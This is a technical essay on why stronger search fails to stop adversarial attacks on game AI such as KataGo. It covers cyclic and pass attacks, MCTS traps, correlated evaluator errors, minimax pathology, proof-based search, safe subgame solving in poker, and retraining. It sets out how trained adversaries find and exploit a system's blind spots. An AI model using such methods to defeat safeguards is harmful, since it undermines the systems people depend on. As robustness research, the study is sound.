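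Such starvation is consistent with the position tests, but the tests do not prove that it caused the failures, because they recorded only which move KataGo ranked first. KataGo may sometimes have examined the right line and still misjudged it, or examined it too rarely to change the average.

### Traps that selective search misses

Chess provides direct evidence that MCTS can overlook short losing sequences that an exhaustive search would find. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a search trap as a position that a player enters through a bad move and from which the opponent can force a win. The trap's level is the length of that forced win, so an exhaustive search one half-move deeper than the level always finds the trap. The paper reports traps of level 5 or below in roughly 12% of its positions from 47 half-moves into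 grandmaster games.

They then tested UCT, an early form of MCTS with no policy network. UCT gives each move a bonus that depends only on how often the search has already tried it. On their scale, a certain loss should score −1. With about as much search as an exhaustive method needed to find the trap, UCT scored a level-5 trap at −0.066, almost the same as the −0.056 it gave its top-ranked move. It scored a level-7 trap at +0.004, compared with +0.011 for its top-ranked move.

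One possible explanation was that UCT had hardly searched the bad move. To test this, the researchers started the search from the position after that move, so every visit went through the trap. For a level-3 trap, UCT's score quickly approached −1. For traps at levels 5 and 7, the score stayed above −0.15 even with ten times as much search as the exhaustive method needed, although some runs on the level-7 trap found the win.

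UCT searched much further ahead than necessary, but along the wrong lines of play. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions deeper than the forced win, where the effort could not help. In the level-7 trap, that share was nearly 95%.

The study reports these scores for only one board at each level, and a good policy network would direct the search towards many chess tactics, so the study is better evidence of how MCTS fails than of how often a modern program would fail.

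Ramanujan and colleagues thought that traps like these were highly unlikely in Go, because the winner depends on territory across the whole board rather than on a single piece. That may well be true of ordinary games, but the cyclic adversary's win depends on capturing one ring, so its positions are much more like the chess traps. Positions that are very rare in normal play can be common against an opponent that sets them up on purpose.

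### Worst-case search times

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows how bad this kind of neglect can get. It introduces a stop-or-continue problem in which a player must pass up every early reward to get the full one. UCT tries stopping first and gets a decent reward. Continuing leads to slightly worse rewards for a long time, so the search spends nearly all its visits on stopping early. Coquelin and Munos call UCT too optimistic because it explores too little and can take a very long time to find a good branch that looked bad at first.

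The proof that Orseau and Munos give for AlphaZero's selection rule uses the same calculation as the Go example above. In a puzzle with D steps, the gap between stopping now and stopping one step later is 1/D. If the search needs m visits to one position on the correct path, it must have visited the position before it at least

(m / (cD))²

times, where c now includes the policy probability. The requirement is roughly squared at each step back towards the start, which is why the total becomes astronomical after only a modest number of steps. Orseau and Munos also corrected an oversight in the 2007 proofs, which had produced even larger numbers. Their corrected bounds still grow as an exponential of an exponential of the depth.

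Exploring more can prevent this, but it makes the search less selective. Coquelin and Munos propose a version of UCT with a much larger exploration bonus near the start of the tree, and prove a far better worst-case guarantee for it. However, this version initially divides its visits almost evenly between the options, for a time that grows exponentially with the tree's depth, even if every outcome in one half of the tree is a win and every outcome in the other half is a loss. In Go, a billion visits spread evenly would run out within about five moves. A search selective enough to play well will therefore always neglect some lines, and an adversary can look for lines that it was wrong to neglect.

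### How training finds traps beyond the search

The adversary can learn where KataGo's search fails without any information about the search, because its training rewards wins. KataGo usually defends and wins if its search can find the adversary's trap. If the trap is slightly too deep, the adversary wins, and training makes it more likely to aim for similar positions.

Later in training, Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's search budget whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Each increase let KataGo detect some traps that had worked before, so the adversary had to find traps that were harder to detect to keep winning. This would explain why three-move traps disappeared from its wins.

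Friedel had to work out by hand how far away the loss of the knight should be. Training an adversary finds this distance by trial and error, and can adjust to a horizon that varies from one line to another. The adversary also doesn't have to search as far as KataGo. It used only 600 visits per move in these games because its networks had already learned which moves lead to the capture.

An adversary trained against at most 131,072 visits set traps that still worked against a billion, about 7,600 times as many. The illustrative calculation suggests why. Even in the zero-gap case, reaching one more move with a policy probability of 0.001 takes about 1,000 times as many visits, so a budget 7,600 times larger reaches only one more such move. With a substantial gap, it may not reach even one. A trap with one or two more unlikely moves than it needed during training could therefore work against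 a much larger search than any the adversary trained against.

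## How search averages out some evaluation errors and magnifies others

A search must combine the scores of the positions it reaches to choose a move, and how it combines them affects what happens to the evaluator's errors. KataGo values a move by averaging the scores of the positions the search has visited below it. Chess programs have traditionally used minimax, which assumes that each player will choose the move with the best score for that player and carries only that score up the tree.

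Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks better than minimax does, because a network can be badly wrong about individual positions. Minimax carries the biggest errors to the top of the tree, while averaging over many positions tends to cancel them out. But errors cancel only if they are largely unrelated, and an adversary can look for positions where the value network makes the same mistake throughout the tree.

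### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that a search averages n scores. Each score has an error with variance s², so s is the typical size of an error, and the errors of any two scores have correlation r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they are identical. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s² (r + (1 − r)/n)

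Only the second term shrinks as the search grows. The table gives the typical error of the average (the square root of this variance) when a single score is typically wrong by 20 percentage points.

| Scores averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 2 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 14.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a million scores are about as accurate as two uncorrelated ones. Even with a correlation of 0.01, they are no better than 100 uncorrelated ones. The formula simplifies MCTS, which chooses which positions to visit partly based on earlier scores, but more visits don't remove a shared error in MCTS either.

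Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias. If every score is 10 points too high, the average is too. This may do no harm, since adding 10 points to every move's score leaves their order unchanged. Errors are harmful when they affect the positions that follow one move more than the positions that follow another.

The cyclic attack probably causes errors like this. Suppose KataGo will lose its ring, and the game, unless it defends immediately, but the value network gives it a 99% chance of winning in every position the search visits. That score is about right after the defensive move and 99 percentage points too high after any other move. More visits only average more of the same scores, so the defensive move still looks no better than the rest.

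Backgammon programs provide a rough test of the difference between random error and bias. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), which reports research from the 1990s, evaluates each move by playing many games from the resulting position and averaging the results. In these games, called rollouts, the dice are random and a simpler program plays both sides. With enough rollouts, the method could cut the points that the simpler program lost through its mistakes by 80% or more.

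The researchers also tried stopping each rollout early and using a neural network's estimate instead of the final result. Decisions got worse, presumably because the network's estimates were biased, but the decline was fairly small in at least some cases, and the shorter rollouts needed much less computing time. A modest bias can therefore be acceptable in ordinary play, but an adversary would look for positions where the bias is large.

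### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

A search also has to choose between moves, and the highest score is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. For example, suppose one move has a true value of 0.60 and twenty others have a true value of 0.50. The evaluator scores each move once, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest score among the twenty weaker moves will average about 0.69, and the best move will score highest only about 22% of the time.

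If all the errors were unrelated, averaging 100 scores for each move would reduce the typical error to 0.01, and the best move would almost always be chosen. If the errors below each move had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, even unlimited averaging would raise the best move's chance of being chosen to only about 35%.

*HAVER* (2024), a paper on estimating the largest of several averages, notes that this overestimation can be large when there are few samples or many options. Best-of-N sampling in language models has the same weakness.

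MCTS reduces the problem by averaging, but this introduces an error in the other direction. The average for a position includes the bad moves that the search tried there, so it tends to underestimate what a good player could achieve. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) proposes a compromise called the power mean. If move *i* has received a share w(i) of the visits and has an average value of X(i), the position's value is

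(Σ w(i) · X(i)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the highest value. If one move has 90 visits and a value of 0.6, and another has 10 visits and a value of 0.2, the average is 0.56, the maximum is 0.60 and the power mean with p = 4 is about 0.585. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) explains that small searches usually use the average because it is more cautious, and that the maximum works better with many samples. Neither the average nor the maximum corrects an error that all the scores share.

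Even when MCTS scores moves by averaging evaluations, it favours overestimated moves because it gives more visits to moves with high scores. The extra visits bring an overestimated move's average down towards its true value if the errors in different positions are unrelated, but if later positions share the same error, the visits seem to confirm the overestimate.

*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) calculates how much a single misleading reward can slow a search. In its example, every position has two possible moves and the policy network gives no guidance. One opening move leads to a small reward, and the solution lies below the other. If the reward is 0.5 and the solution is 21 moves deep, AlphaZero's selection rule needs at least 270 billion visits to find it, while a level-by-level search needs at most about four million. The reward stays the same however many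 positions the search visits below it, so it acts like a shared error rather than a random one.

Averaging can also delay the effect of a correct score. Suppose a search has visited one of KataGo's moves 100,000 times, with an average score of 99%, and then finds that the opponent can force a win. If every later visit scores 0%, the average falls to 98% after about 1,000 more visits. That may be enough to send later visits to other moves, but a program that plays its most-visited move will not change its choice until another move has more visits. Minimax would use the new score immediately, but it would react just as quickly to a single wrong score, which is why Silver and colleagues prefer averages.

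### Why deeper minimax search can make decisions worse

Around 1980, researchers tried to explain mathematically why deeper search made game programs stronger, but their models predicted the opposite. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) describes an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes decisions more and more random. Don Beal independently found the same effect, which became known as minimax pathology, and Judea Pearl later analysed it.

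According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Nau's analysis assumed two moves per position, final results that were either wins or losses, and no relationship between the values of neighbouring positions. Under these assumptions, a position is lost for the player to move if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The problem arises because a search that wrongly evaluates either move as a win will also evaluate the whole position as a win.

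Errors do less harm in winning positions, because a search can overlook one winning move and still find another. But if each position has only two moves, there is often only one winning move. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 1% of positions at random, and about 62% of positions are wins for the player to move, which is the proportion that stays constant from level to level in such a tree. After minimax has carried the scores up two levels, the error rate is about 1.5%, and after ten levels it is about 7.5%. Deeper search would still give perfect decisions if it reached the end of every game, but until then each extra level raises the error rate.

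*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) points out that, in practice, programs play better when they search deeper. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), the most common explanation is that nearby positions in real games have similar values. A chess player who has lost a queen is probably losing in nearly every position that follows, so a search has many chances to detect the loss. When Nau added strong dependencies between neighbouring positions to a simulation, the pathology could disappear.

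The early models also made unrealistic assumptions about the evaluator's errors. They treated every misjudgement as equally serious, whereas a real evaluator is most likely to misjudge close positions, where choosing the wrong move does little harm. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* finds that giving positions a range of values, instead of only win or loss, and modelling the errors to match is enough to remove the pathology.

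Looking further ahead can also make decisions worse in real games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations where this happened in all three games it tested, which were chess (two endgames), a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The effect was strongest when there were many moves per position, neighbouring positions had little similarity, and the evaluator could give only a few different scores.

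Similarity between positions helps only if the evaluator can detect what they have in common. When most positions below a move are lost and the evaluator's errors are unrelated, many of its scores will be correct and the search will usually detect the danger. If the evaluator cannot detect the danger, it will probably be wrong about nearly all of the positions because they are similar.

### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

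Averaging does not prevent pathology. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested UCT, the early form of MCTS with no policy network, on artificial games in which one side or the other can force a win from every position. They varied the games' critical rate. When the player to move can win, one randomly chosen move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. The rate ranges from 0, where every move keeps the win, to 1, where only one does.

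They proved that, at a critical rate of 1, UCT can make worse decisions with more search even if its evaluator is perfect. The reason is easiest to see with two moves per position. Suppose a player has a winning move and a losing move, and the search explores everything below them equally. The position right after the winning move is a win for this player (100%), and the one after the losing move is a loss (0%). One half-move later, the shares of positions that are wins for this player are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves each time, so after ten half-moves it is about a tenth of a percentage point.

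In every winning position in such a tree, one of the two moves gives up the win, so the average result soon depends little on who was winning at the start. The positions the search happens to reach at the deepest level can then affect the average more than the original move does. Minimax with a perfect evaluator would not have this problem, because it ignores the bad moves instead of averaging over them.

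The theorem applies only to searches that explore far more than any sensible program would. For a search of just 100 positions, it requires an exploration constant of about 330, while Nguyen and Ramanujan's scores are all between 0 and 1. Their experiments are more worrying because pathology often appeared at much lower exploration constants. They ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions on 500 games for each combination of settings, using scores based on those of the chess engine Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions with every exploration constant and number of moves they tried. At 0.9, the effect was strongest with many moves and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

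These results complicate Coquelin and Munos's proposal that UCT explore more to avoid neglecting good moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan warn that too much exploration may create problems of its own.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for about 20,000 chess positions in each of several samples. Roughly 40 to 50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9, yet chess programs benefit greatly from search. This may be partly because the experiments drew each position's score at random from the scores of won or lost chess positions. In a real game, an advantage such as an extra queen usually stays on the board, so the evaluator has more chances to detect it in later positions.

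The experiments also used UCT's selection rule rather than KataGo's, and KataGo has a strong policy network that steers it away from most bad moves. With more search, KataGo won more often against the cyclic adversary and found more of the winning moves in the position tests, so these results are not an example of pathology.

### Evidence of a shared error in KataGo

The clearest measurement of bias comes from the pass attack. After KataGo's last move in each of the 250 sample games, its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5%. Its score predictions were too high by about 221 points on average.

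Wang and colleagues give a mean squared error of 49,742 for KataGo at almost the same stage of the game. The square of 221 is about 48,800, so if the two figures describe the same error, roughly 98% of it was a constant bias and only about 2% varied from game to game. Averaging predictions from all 250 games would hardly have helped. The adversary's own value network had a mean squared error of only 3.18, a typical error of less than two points, so a network of this type can clearly learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because the positions were so different from those in its training games.

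A little search stopped the pass attack despite the enormous bias, probably because the search could reach the exact result. In the cyclic attack, the capture is further away, so the search must rely on the network's estimates for much longer.

Wang and colleagues tracked KataGo's predictions of the winner during games against the cyclic adversary. KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. They measured its errors with a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.69 if KataGo gave the winner a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave the winner a 1% chance. In games that KataGo lost, the penalty was unusually high for most of the game and fell close to its self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. The adversary's predictions changed much more slowly and were less confident.

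The label of 4,096 visits suggests that KataGo's estimates of more than 99% in these games include the results of the search. If so, nearly all the positions it examined must have looked like wins. For the scores to average 99%, no more than about 40 of the 4,096 could have been 0%, and no more than about 80 could have been 50% or lower. The exact limits may differ slightly because KataGo doesn't always weight all visits equally.

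It is unclear from this how many of those positions were really lost. Some may have included a successful defence, in which case a high score was correct. In others, the search may not have reached the moves the adversary needed to follow up its threat. Measuring the correlation between the errors would require the true value of each position in the tree as well as its score, but Wang and colleagues report only the combined estimates.

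### What happens inside the network

To find out why KataGo misjudges rings, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions. In each pair, they broke the ring or left it incomplete by recolouring one or two stones or moving a stone one space. These changes did not affect which groups were alive or which player was winning. In two of the pairs, many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two positions very differently. The researchers ran the network without search, so the difference came from the network itself.

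They then looked at the network's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates and passes to the next. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels responded very differently to the complete and broken rings across the whole board. Earlier layers had no comparable pattern. When the ring was already broken and the researchers changed a stone that didn't matter, the channels responded normally.

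The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. This makes them more likely to be involved in the error, but Wang and colleagues caution that they may not cause it. Other differences between the two networks became pronounced a few layers earlier, around layers 21 and 22. The researchers studied only a few positions and did not report changing the channels directly to see whether KataGo's evaluation improved.

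The link between this analysis and KataGo's losses with search is inferred, but well supported. KataGo uses the same network to score every position in the tree. The ring stays on the board in almost every line until a player captures it or breaks it open, so whatever makes the network overrate it at the start is likely to affect most of the positions that follow. The policy network shares most of its layers with the value network, and it could have a related error that keeps the search away from the adversary's best moves. This would make the problem worse, but the activation analysis does not test it.

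### Using the search to correct shared errors

A search can sometimes detect a systematic error and correct it. KataGo's documentation describes a method, added in late 2020, that groups positions if the same player made the last move at the same point, the move before it was also at the same point, and the surrounding 5 × 5 area looks the same. The program compares the network's score for each position with the average from the search below it. If the network tends to be too optimistic about a group, the program lowers the scores of other positions in that group by 35% of the average error.

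The documentation reports an improvement of 30 to 60 Elo points, enough to win about 54 to 59% of games against the same program without the correction. The release notes for KataGo 1.8.0 give a slightly lower figure of 20 to 50 points with several thousand visits. These gains are good evidence that some of the network's errors repeat across the tree even in ordinary games. The method can use what the search finds in one part of the tree to improve evaluations in another, which simple averaging does not do. The chess engine Stockfish 18's Correction History feature also adjusts evaluations using patterns found during the search.

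This kind of correction probably offers limited protection against the cyclic attack. It can measure an error only after the search has found a better estimate deeper in the tree. If the network also rates the ring as safe at that depth, there will be no measured error to correct. Most rings are also too large to fit inside a 5 × 5 area, so the method may group dangerous positions with harmless ones.

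KataGo 1.16.4 (October 2025) has an experimental feature for analysing games. If the user steps forward through a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, KataGo is much more likely to find that move from the earlier position. The feature is off by default and requires the user to lead the program into the right line first.

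## Search that rests on exact results or proven bounds

A search can correct its evaluator only if it finds something more reliable than the evaluator's own scores. In some positions, a program can prove from the rules of the game alone that a group is safe or that a move wins.

### Stones that the opponent can never capture

Wang and colleagues used a proof of this kind to stop the pass attack. A group is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner always passes. David Benson's 1976 algorithm finds these groups without a search. An enclosed region is vital to a chain if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that chain. The algorithm discards every chain with fewer than two vital regions, then every region that borders a discarded chain, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining chains are pass-alive.

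The team's rule forbids KataGo from passing until it has no legal moves outside the territory of its own pass-alive groups. It also forbids moves inside that territory, because they could fill KataGo's own liberties and eventually lose the area. With this rule in place, the pass attack lost all 1,000 test games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. Against ordinary KataGo, the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both sides used 2,048 visits.

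The rule guarantees only that KataGo cannot end the game by passing while it still has legal moves elsewhere. Benson's algorithm does not determine whether a group will survive if its owner would have to answer an attack, and many healthy groups are of this kind. The ring in the cyclic attack is not pass-alive, but so many healthy groups also fail this test that failing it is not a useful warning. KataGo still judges such groups with its networks, and the cyclic attack, which the team found next, exploits that judgement.

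The rule also created a new weakness in positions called seki, where opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, but a program that cannot pass eventually has to play there. In the team's example, ordinary KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, while KataGo with the rule plays in the seki and loses by 25.5. The team discovered this when another adversary, trained from a copy of an early KataGo network, consistently set up such positions. That adversary lost to KataGo without the rule.

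### Proven wins and losses in the tree

Chess and checkers programs use endgame tables to apply exact results on a larger scale. To build a table, a program starts from finished positions and works backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. A search that reaches a position in the table can look up its true result. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, note that by 2007 researchers had found the value of checkers under perfect play and an optimal strategy for it, although the game has 5 × 10^20 states. Endgame tables suit games in which captures reduce the number of pieces. In Go the board fills up, so there is no small set of endings to tabulate.

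MCTS can also prove exact results during search. Ordinary MCTS averages the result of a finished game with other estimates, which hides the fact that the result was certain. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver*, by Winands, Björnsson and Saito, keeps proven results separate and passes them up the tree by the same logic as an endgame table. A position is a proven win if at least one move is proven to win, and a proven loss only if every move is proven to lose.

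Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) played better when it could also prove forced wins in Lines of Action, a board game in which players try to connect all their pieces. In one position, five seconds of ordinary MCTS chose a move that won 67.2% of its simulated games but lost by force in eight half-moves. The correct move forced a win in seven half-moves but won only 48.2% of its simulated games. Ordinary MCTS chose it when given 60 seconds, while the version with proofs found and proved the win in less than a second. In a match between the two versions, the one with proofs scored 65%.

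However, proofs did not make up for weak evaluation. They raised the score against the strongest version of a leading Lines of Action program only from 7% to 12%.

Proving a win also avoids the delay that averaging causes. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) recommends playing a move proven to win, even if the search has visited it only a few times.

In games with more than two outcomes, search needs score bounds as well as proven wins and losses. In *Score Bounded Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave and Saffidine store a proven minimum and maximum score for each position. The search can safely drop a move if its maximum is no higher than another move's minimum. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) combines these bounds with counts of how much remains to be proved, and reports win rates of around 80% in 8 of 11 board games.

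### Why the cyclic trap is too far from a proof

To prove that the adversary wins, a search needs only one winning move on each of the adversary's turns, but it must cover every legal reply by KataGo. The traps that beat KataGo at ten million visits averaged about eight moves. In a nine-move trap, KataGo has four turns, so with 100 legal moves on each, the proof would have to cover up to 100 million lines, even if the search were given all of the adversary's moves.

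*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) defines a proof as a tree in which every line ends in a finished game that the winner has won. A search that reaches the capture of the ring does not meet this standard, because KataGo and the adversary may play another hundred moves after the ring can no longer be saved. The value network's estimate is much better once the stones are gone, but it is still an estimate. In the pass attack, by contrast, the finished game was two moves away.

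A program could try to prove only that the ring will be captured. KataGo already gives its network a local result of this kind, a map of the stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, which is a long chase where almost every move is forced. Fights with more choices are much harder to settle. Cazenave and Saffidine tested their method on small artificial sekis with two shared liberties. With three other liberties on one side and four on the other, a solver without bounds failed to finish within a million simulated games, while the best version with bounds needed about 58,000. With six on each side, no version finished within a million. Those problems involve two opposing groups, while the cyclic attack involves a ring, the group inside it and the stones around it.

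### Why solving part of a poker game can backfire

In games with hidden information, a search can calculate every payoff correctly and still make a player more exploitable. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin game. The coin's owner sees how it landed and either sells it or plays. On average, selling earns the owner $0.50 after heads and costs the owner $0.50 after tails. If the owner plays, a second player guesses how the coin landed or forfeits. The owner loses $1 if the guess is right and gains $1 otherwise.

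The guesser should choose heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing then earns the owner exactly as much as selling, and the owner averages $0 over the whole game.

Suppose the guesser starts with a worse strategy, computed in advance, that guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. Poker researchers call a precomputed strategy for the whole game a blueprint. In this blueprint, the owner plays three-quarters of the coins that land heads and half of those that land tails. If the owner follows it, a coin that is played is heads with probability 0.375 / 0.625, or 60%. A search that takes this figure as given will always guess heads.

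The owner can respond by selling after heads and playing after tails, which earns $0.75 on average, compared with at most $0.50 against the blueprint. The search has raised the guesser's exploitability by half because it treated the owner's earlier behaviour as fixed. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving, where a subgame is roughly everything that can follow a given series of public actions.

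### Guaranteeing the opponent no more than before

Burch and colleagues make the search safe by letting the opponent decline to enter the subgame and instead take the amount that a best response to the blueprint would have earned there. In the coin game, the owner could take $0 after heads or $0.50 after tails. The guesser can always hold the owner to these amounts by following the blueprint, so an optimal solution never gives the owner more.

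Under this constraint, a guesser who never forfeits must guess heads between 50% and 75% of the time. The owner's best average is then between $0.25 and $0.50, no more than the owner could earn against the blueprint. But the constraint also rules out the ideal strategy of guessing heads 25% of the time, because that would let the owner earn $0.50 by playing after heads. Brown and Sandholm loosen the constraint when the opponent has already given up a better option. The owner can already earn $0.50 by selling after heads, so the guesser can let playing earn the same amount without giving the owner a reason to switch.

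Burch and colleagues prove that exploitability does not rise if the opponent's best-response value is no higher than before in every situation the opponent could be in at the start of the subgame. Their method ensures this when the search solves the subgame all the way to its real payoffs and the amounts for leaving are exact. With errors, exploitability can rise by at most

(k − 1) · e + d

where k is the number of such situations, e is the most by which the stored values understate what the opponent could earn in any of them, and d is the exploitability of the new solution within the modified subgame.

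They tested this on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. Starting from an almost perfect strategy, they discarded everything after the first betting round and recomputed it. With more computation, the safe method's exploitability kept falling towards zero, while the unsafe method's levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. They also tried to improve a cruder strategy, which was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. The safe method reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, and the unsafe method ended at 0.39. Yet the unsafe method did better against the original strategy, by about 0.004 chips per hand.

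Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in larger poker games. To make a blueprint affordable, they grouped similar hands into buckets, and more buckets gave a more detailed strategy. These are the results for one game, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Strategy | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe search | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
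| Safe search (Burch and colleagues' method) | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |

Unsafe search beat this safe method in eight of nine tests across three games, so the lack of a guarantee often did no harm. In the ninth test, unsafe search made the best blueprint for this game almost ten times as exploitable.

### Stopping before the end of the game

In large games, a search has to stop early and estimate the values of the positions it reaches, which is harder with hidden information than in Go. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every move has an expected value of exactly 0. A search that looks one move ahead and uses these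 correct values rates all three moves equally, so it might always play rock and lose to paper.

Their solution lets the opponent choose at the depth limit between several strategies for the rest of the game, each with its own value. They prove that this can recover a perfect strategy, but the proof requires exact leaf values for every deterministic opponent strategy against a perfect player. It also assumes that the player has played perfectly so far, and that the search has the value a best-responding opponent could earn at the start of the subgame.

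In practice, the method estimates the values from a blueprint and uses about four to ten opponent strategies. In a test of how to answer an unexpected bet, search with one value per leaf was more exploitable than treating the bet as a similar one from the blueprint. With 16 values, search was nearly as good as if the blueprint had included the bet. In full-size poker matches, one value per leaf still cut the program's losses to a former competition champion from 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 10, and several values turned the loss into a small win.

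Brown and Sandholm also prove that, when the values at the start of a subgame are estimated, a variant of their method is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only the subgames. Here Δ is the largest error in any estimate. The proof still requires the search to reach the end of the game. An evaluator that is accurate on average can have a large Δ if its estimate for a single situation is far off.

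More recent work retrains a neural network during play. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, penalise the new strategy for moving away from the blueprint. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε, the largest payoff is M and the penalty has strength η, the new exploitability is at most

ε + M · √(4ε/η)

For ε = 0.01, M = 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is about 0.64, so the bound is useful only with an excellent blueprint or a strong penalty. The bound also assumes that the method solves the whole game with its true payoffs, and exploitability can exceed it when the method changes only a subgame. When an opponent opts out, their version of the safe method gives it a learned estimate instead of the exact best-response value, so Burch and colleagues' guarantee does not strictly apply to that version either.

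### Strong search without a guarantee

Safe methods usually need to list the possible hidden states. In two-player Texas hold'em, an opponent can have 1,326 different hands. The card game Legends of Code and Magic has about 2^101 possible hidden states when the battle begins. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) therefore samples possible opponent hands and decks, simulates one reply for each, scores the results with a value network and plays the plan with the best average. Like the unsafe search in the coin game, this method fails to account for how the opponent might change strategy elsewhere.

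Rubin's program won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL, the reigning champion, which does not search. The same network won only 26.8% when it played without search. But these games were all against one fixed opponent, so the gain puts no limit on how much a different opponent could win.

Rubin therefore trained attackers against ByteRL and two versions of the search program. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL, 61.9% against the search program with 16 sampled worlds, and 69.3% against it with 64. ByteRL was much easier to exploit, although it had been almost an even match for Rubin's program. More sampling did not make the search program safer, but Rubin trained only one attacker per version, so the difference between 61.9% and 69.3% could be due to chance.

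The experiment is weaker evidence that search itself caused the improvement over ByteRL. Rubin did not report an attack on the search program's own network with search turned off, so some of the difference could come from the network. In these tests, the search programs also knew the opponent's deck list, unlike the program in the 10,000-game match. Rubin did not measure that program's exploitability but expects it to be higher.

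## Retraining the evaluator compared with searching more

Proofs and larger searches leave a program's networks unchanged, so the program has to work around the same mistakes in every game. Developers can instead retrain the networks, as KataGo's developer did after the cyclic attack became public. The two remedies can therefore be compared on the same weakness.

### How self-play turns search into training data

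For each position in a self-play game, an AlphaZero-style program stores the share of visits π(a) that its search gave to each move *a*. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities P(a) and its value v to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log P(a)

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach the search's visit shares. (KataGo uses a different formula for the first term, with the same aim.) If the network gave a move a probability of 5% and the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises the probability, and the next search tries the move sooner. Researchers call this distillation, because the network learns to produce in one step some of what the search worked out.

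Training searches are fairly small. According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's self-play used at most 1,500 visits per move until March 2023 and at most 2,000 after that. In the position tests, KataGo usually needed far more visits to find the move that saved its ring.

The result of the game can correct errors that such a search misses, because it becomes the training target for every position in the game, including those long before the decisive capture. But this only works if one of the players makes the capture. If both copies of KataGo rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it. The side with the ring may then win, which would reinforce the wrong evaluation.

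Rare positions also have little influence on training, because training reduces the average error over all the stored positions. If rings appeared in one position in a million, and the network was as wrong as possible about every one, they would add only 0.000004 to the average of the first term. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of Tseng and colleagues' work, KataGo's developer explains that self-play covers ordinary fights between large groups fairly well but includes too few rings. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough to rings.

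The same thing can happen without an adversary. Early KataGo networks misplayed a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger until the developer added positions from it to the training games. By 2023, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games started from custom positions that self-play rarely reaches. Tseng and colleagues trained their own program without these positions. Ryan Li, a professional player, beat it after using the Flying Dagger to gain a large early advantage. In a second game, Li agreed to avoid the opening and lost.

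### KataGo's added ring positions

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. This put rings of stones into the training data and often brought the capture close enough for a small search to find. The totals on KataGo's training site give about 50 training positions per game, which suggests that the network released in May 2023 had learned from only about 4,000 such games.

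Wang and colleagues found that a little retraining was enough to stop their original adversary, and helped far more against it than a very large search. The adversary won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) against KataGo's retrained May 2023 network without search, and 0 of 50 when KataGo used 32 visits. The June 2022 network had lost 72% of its games to the same adversary even when KataGo used ten million visits.

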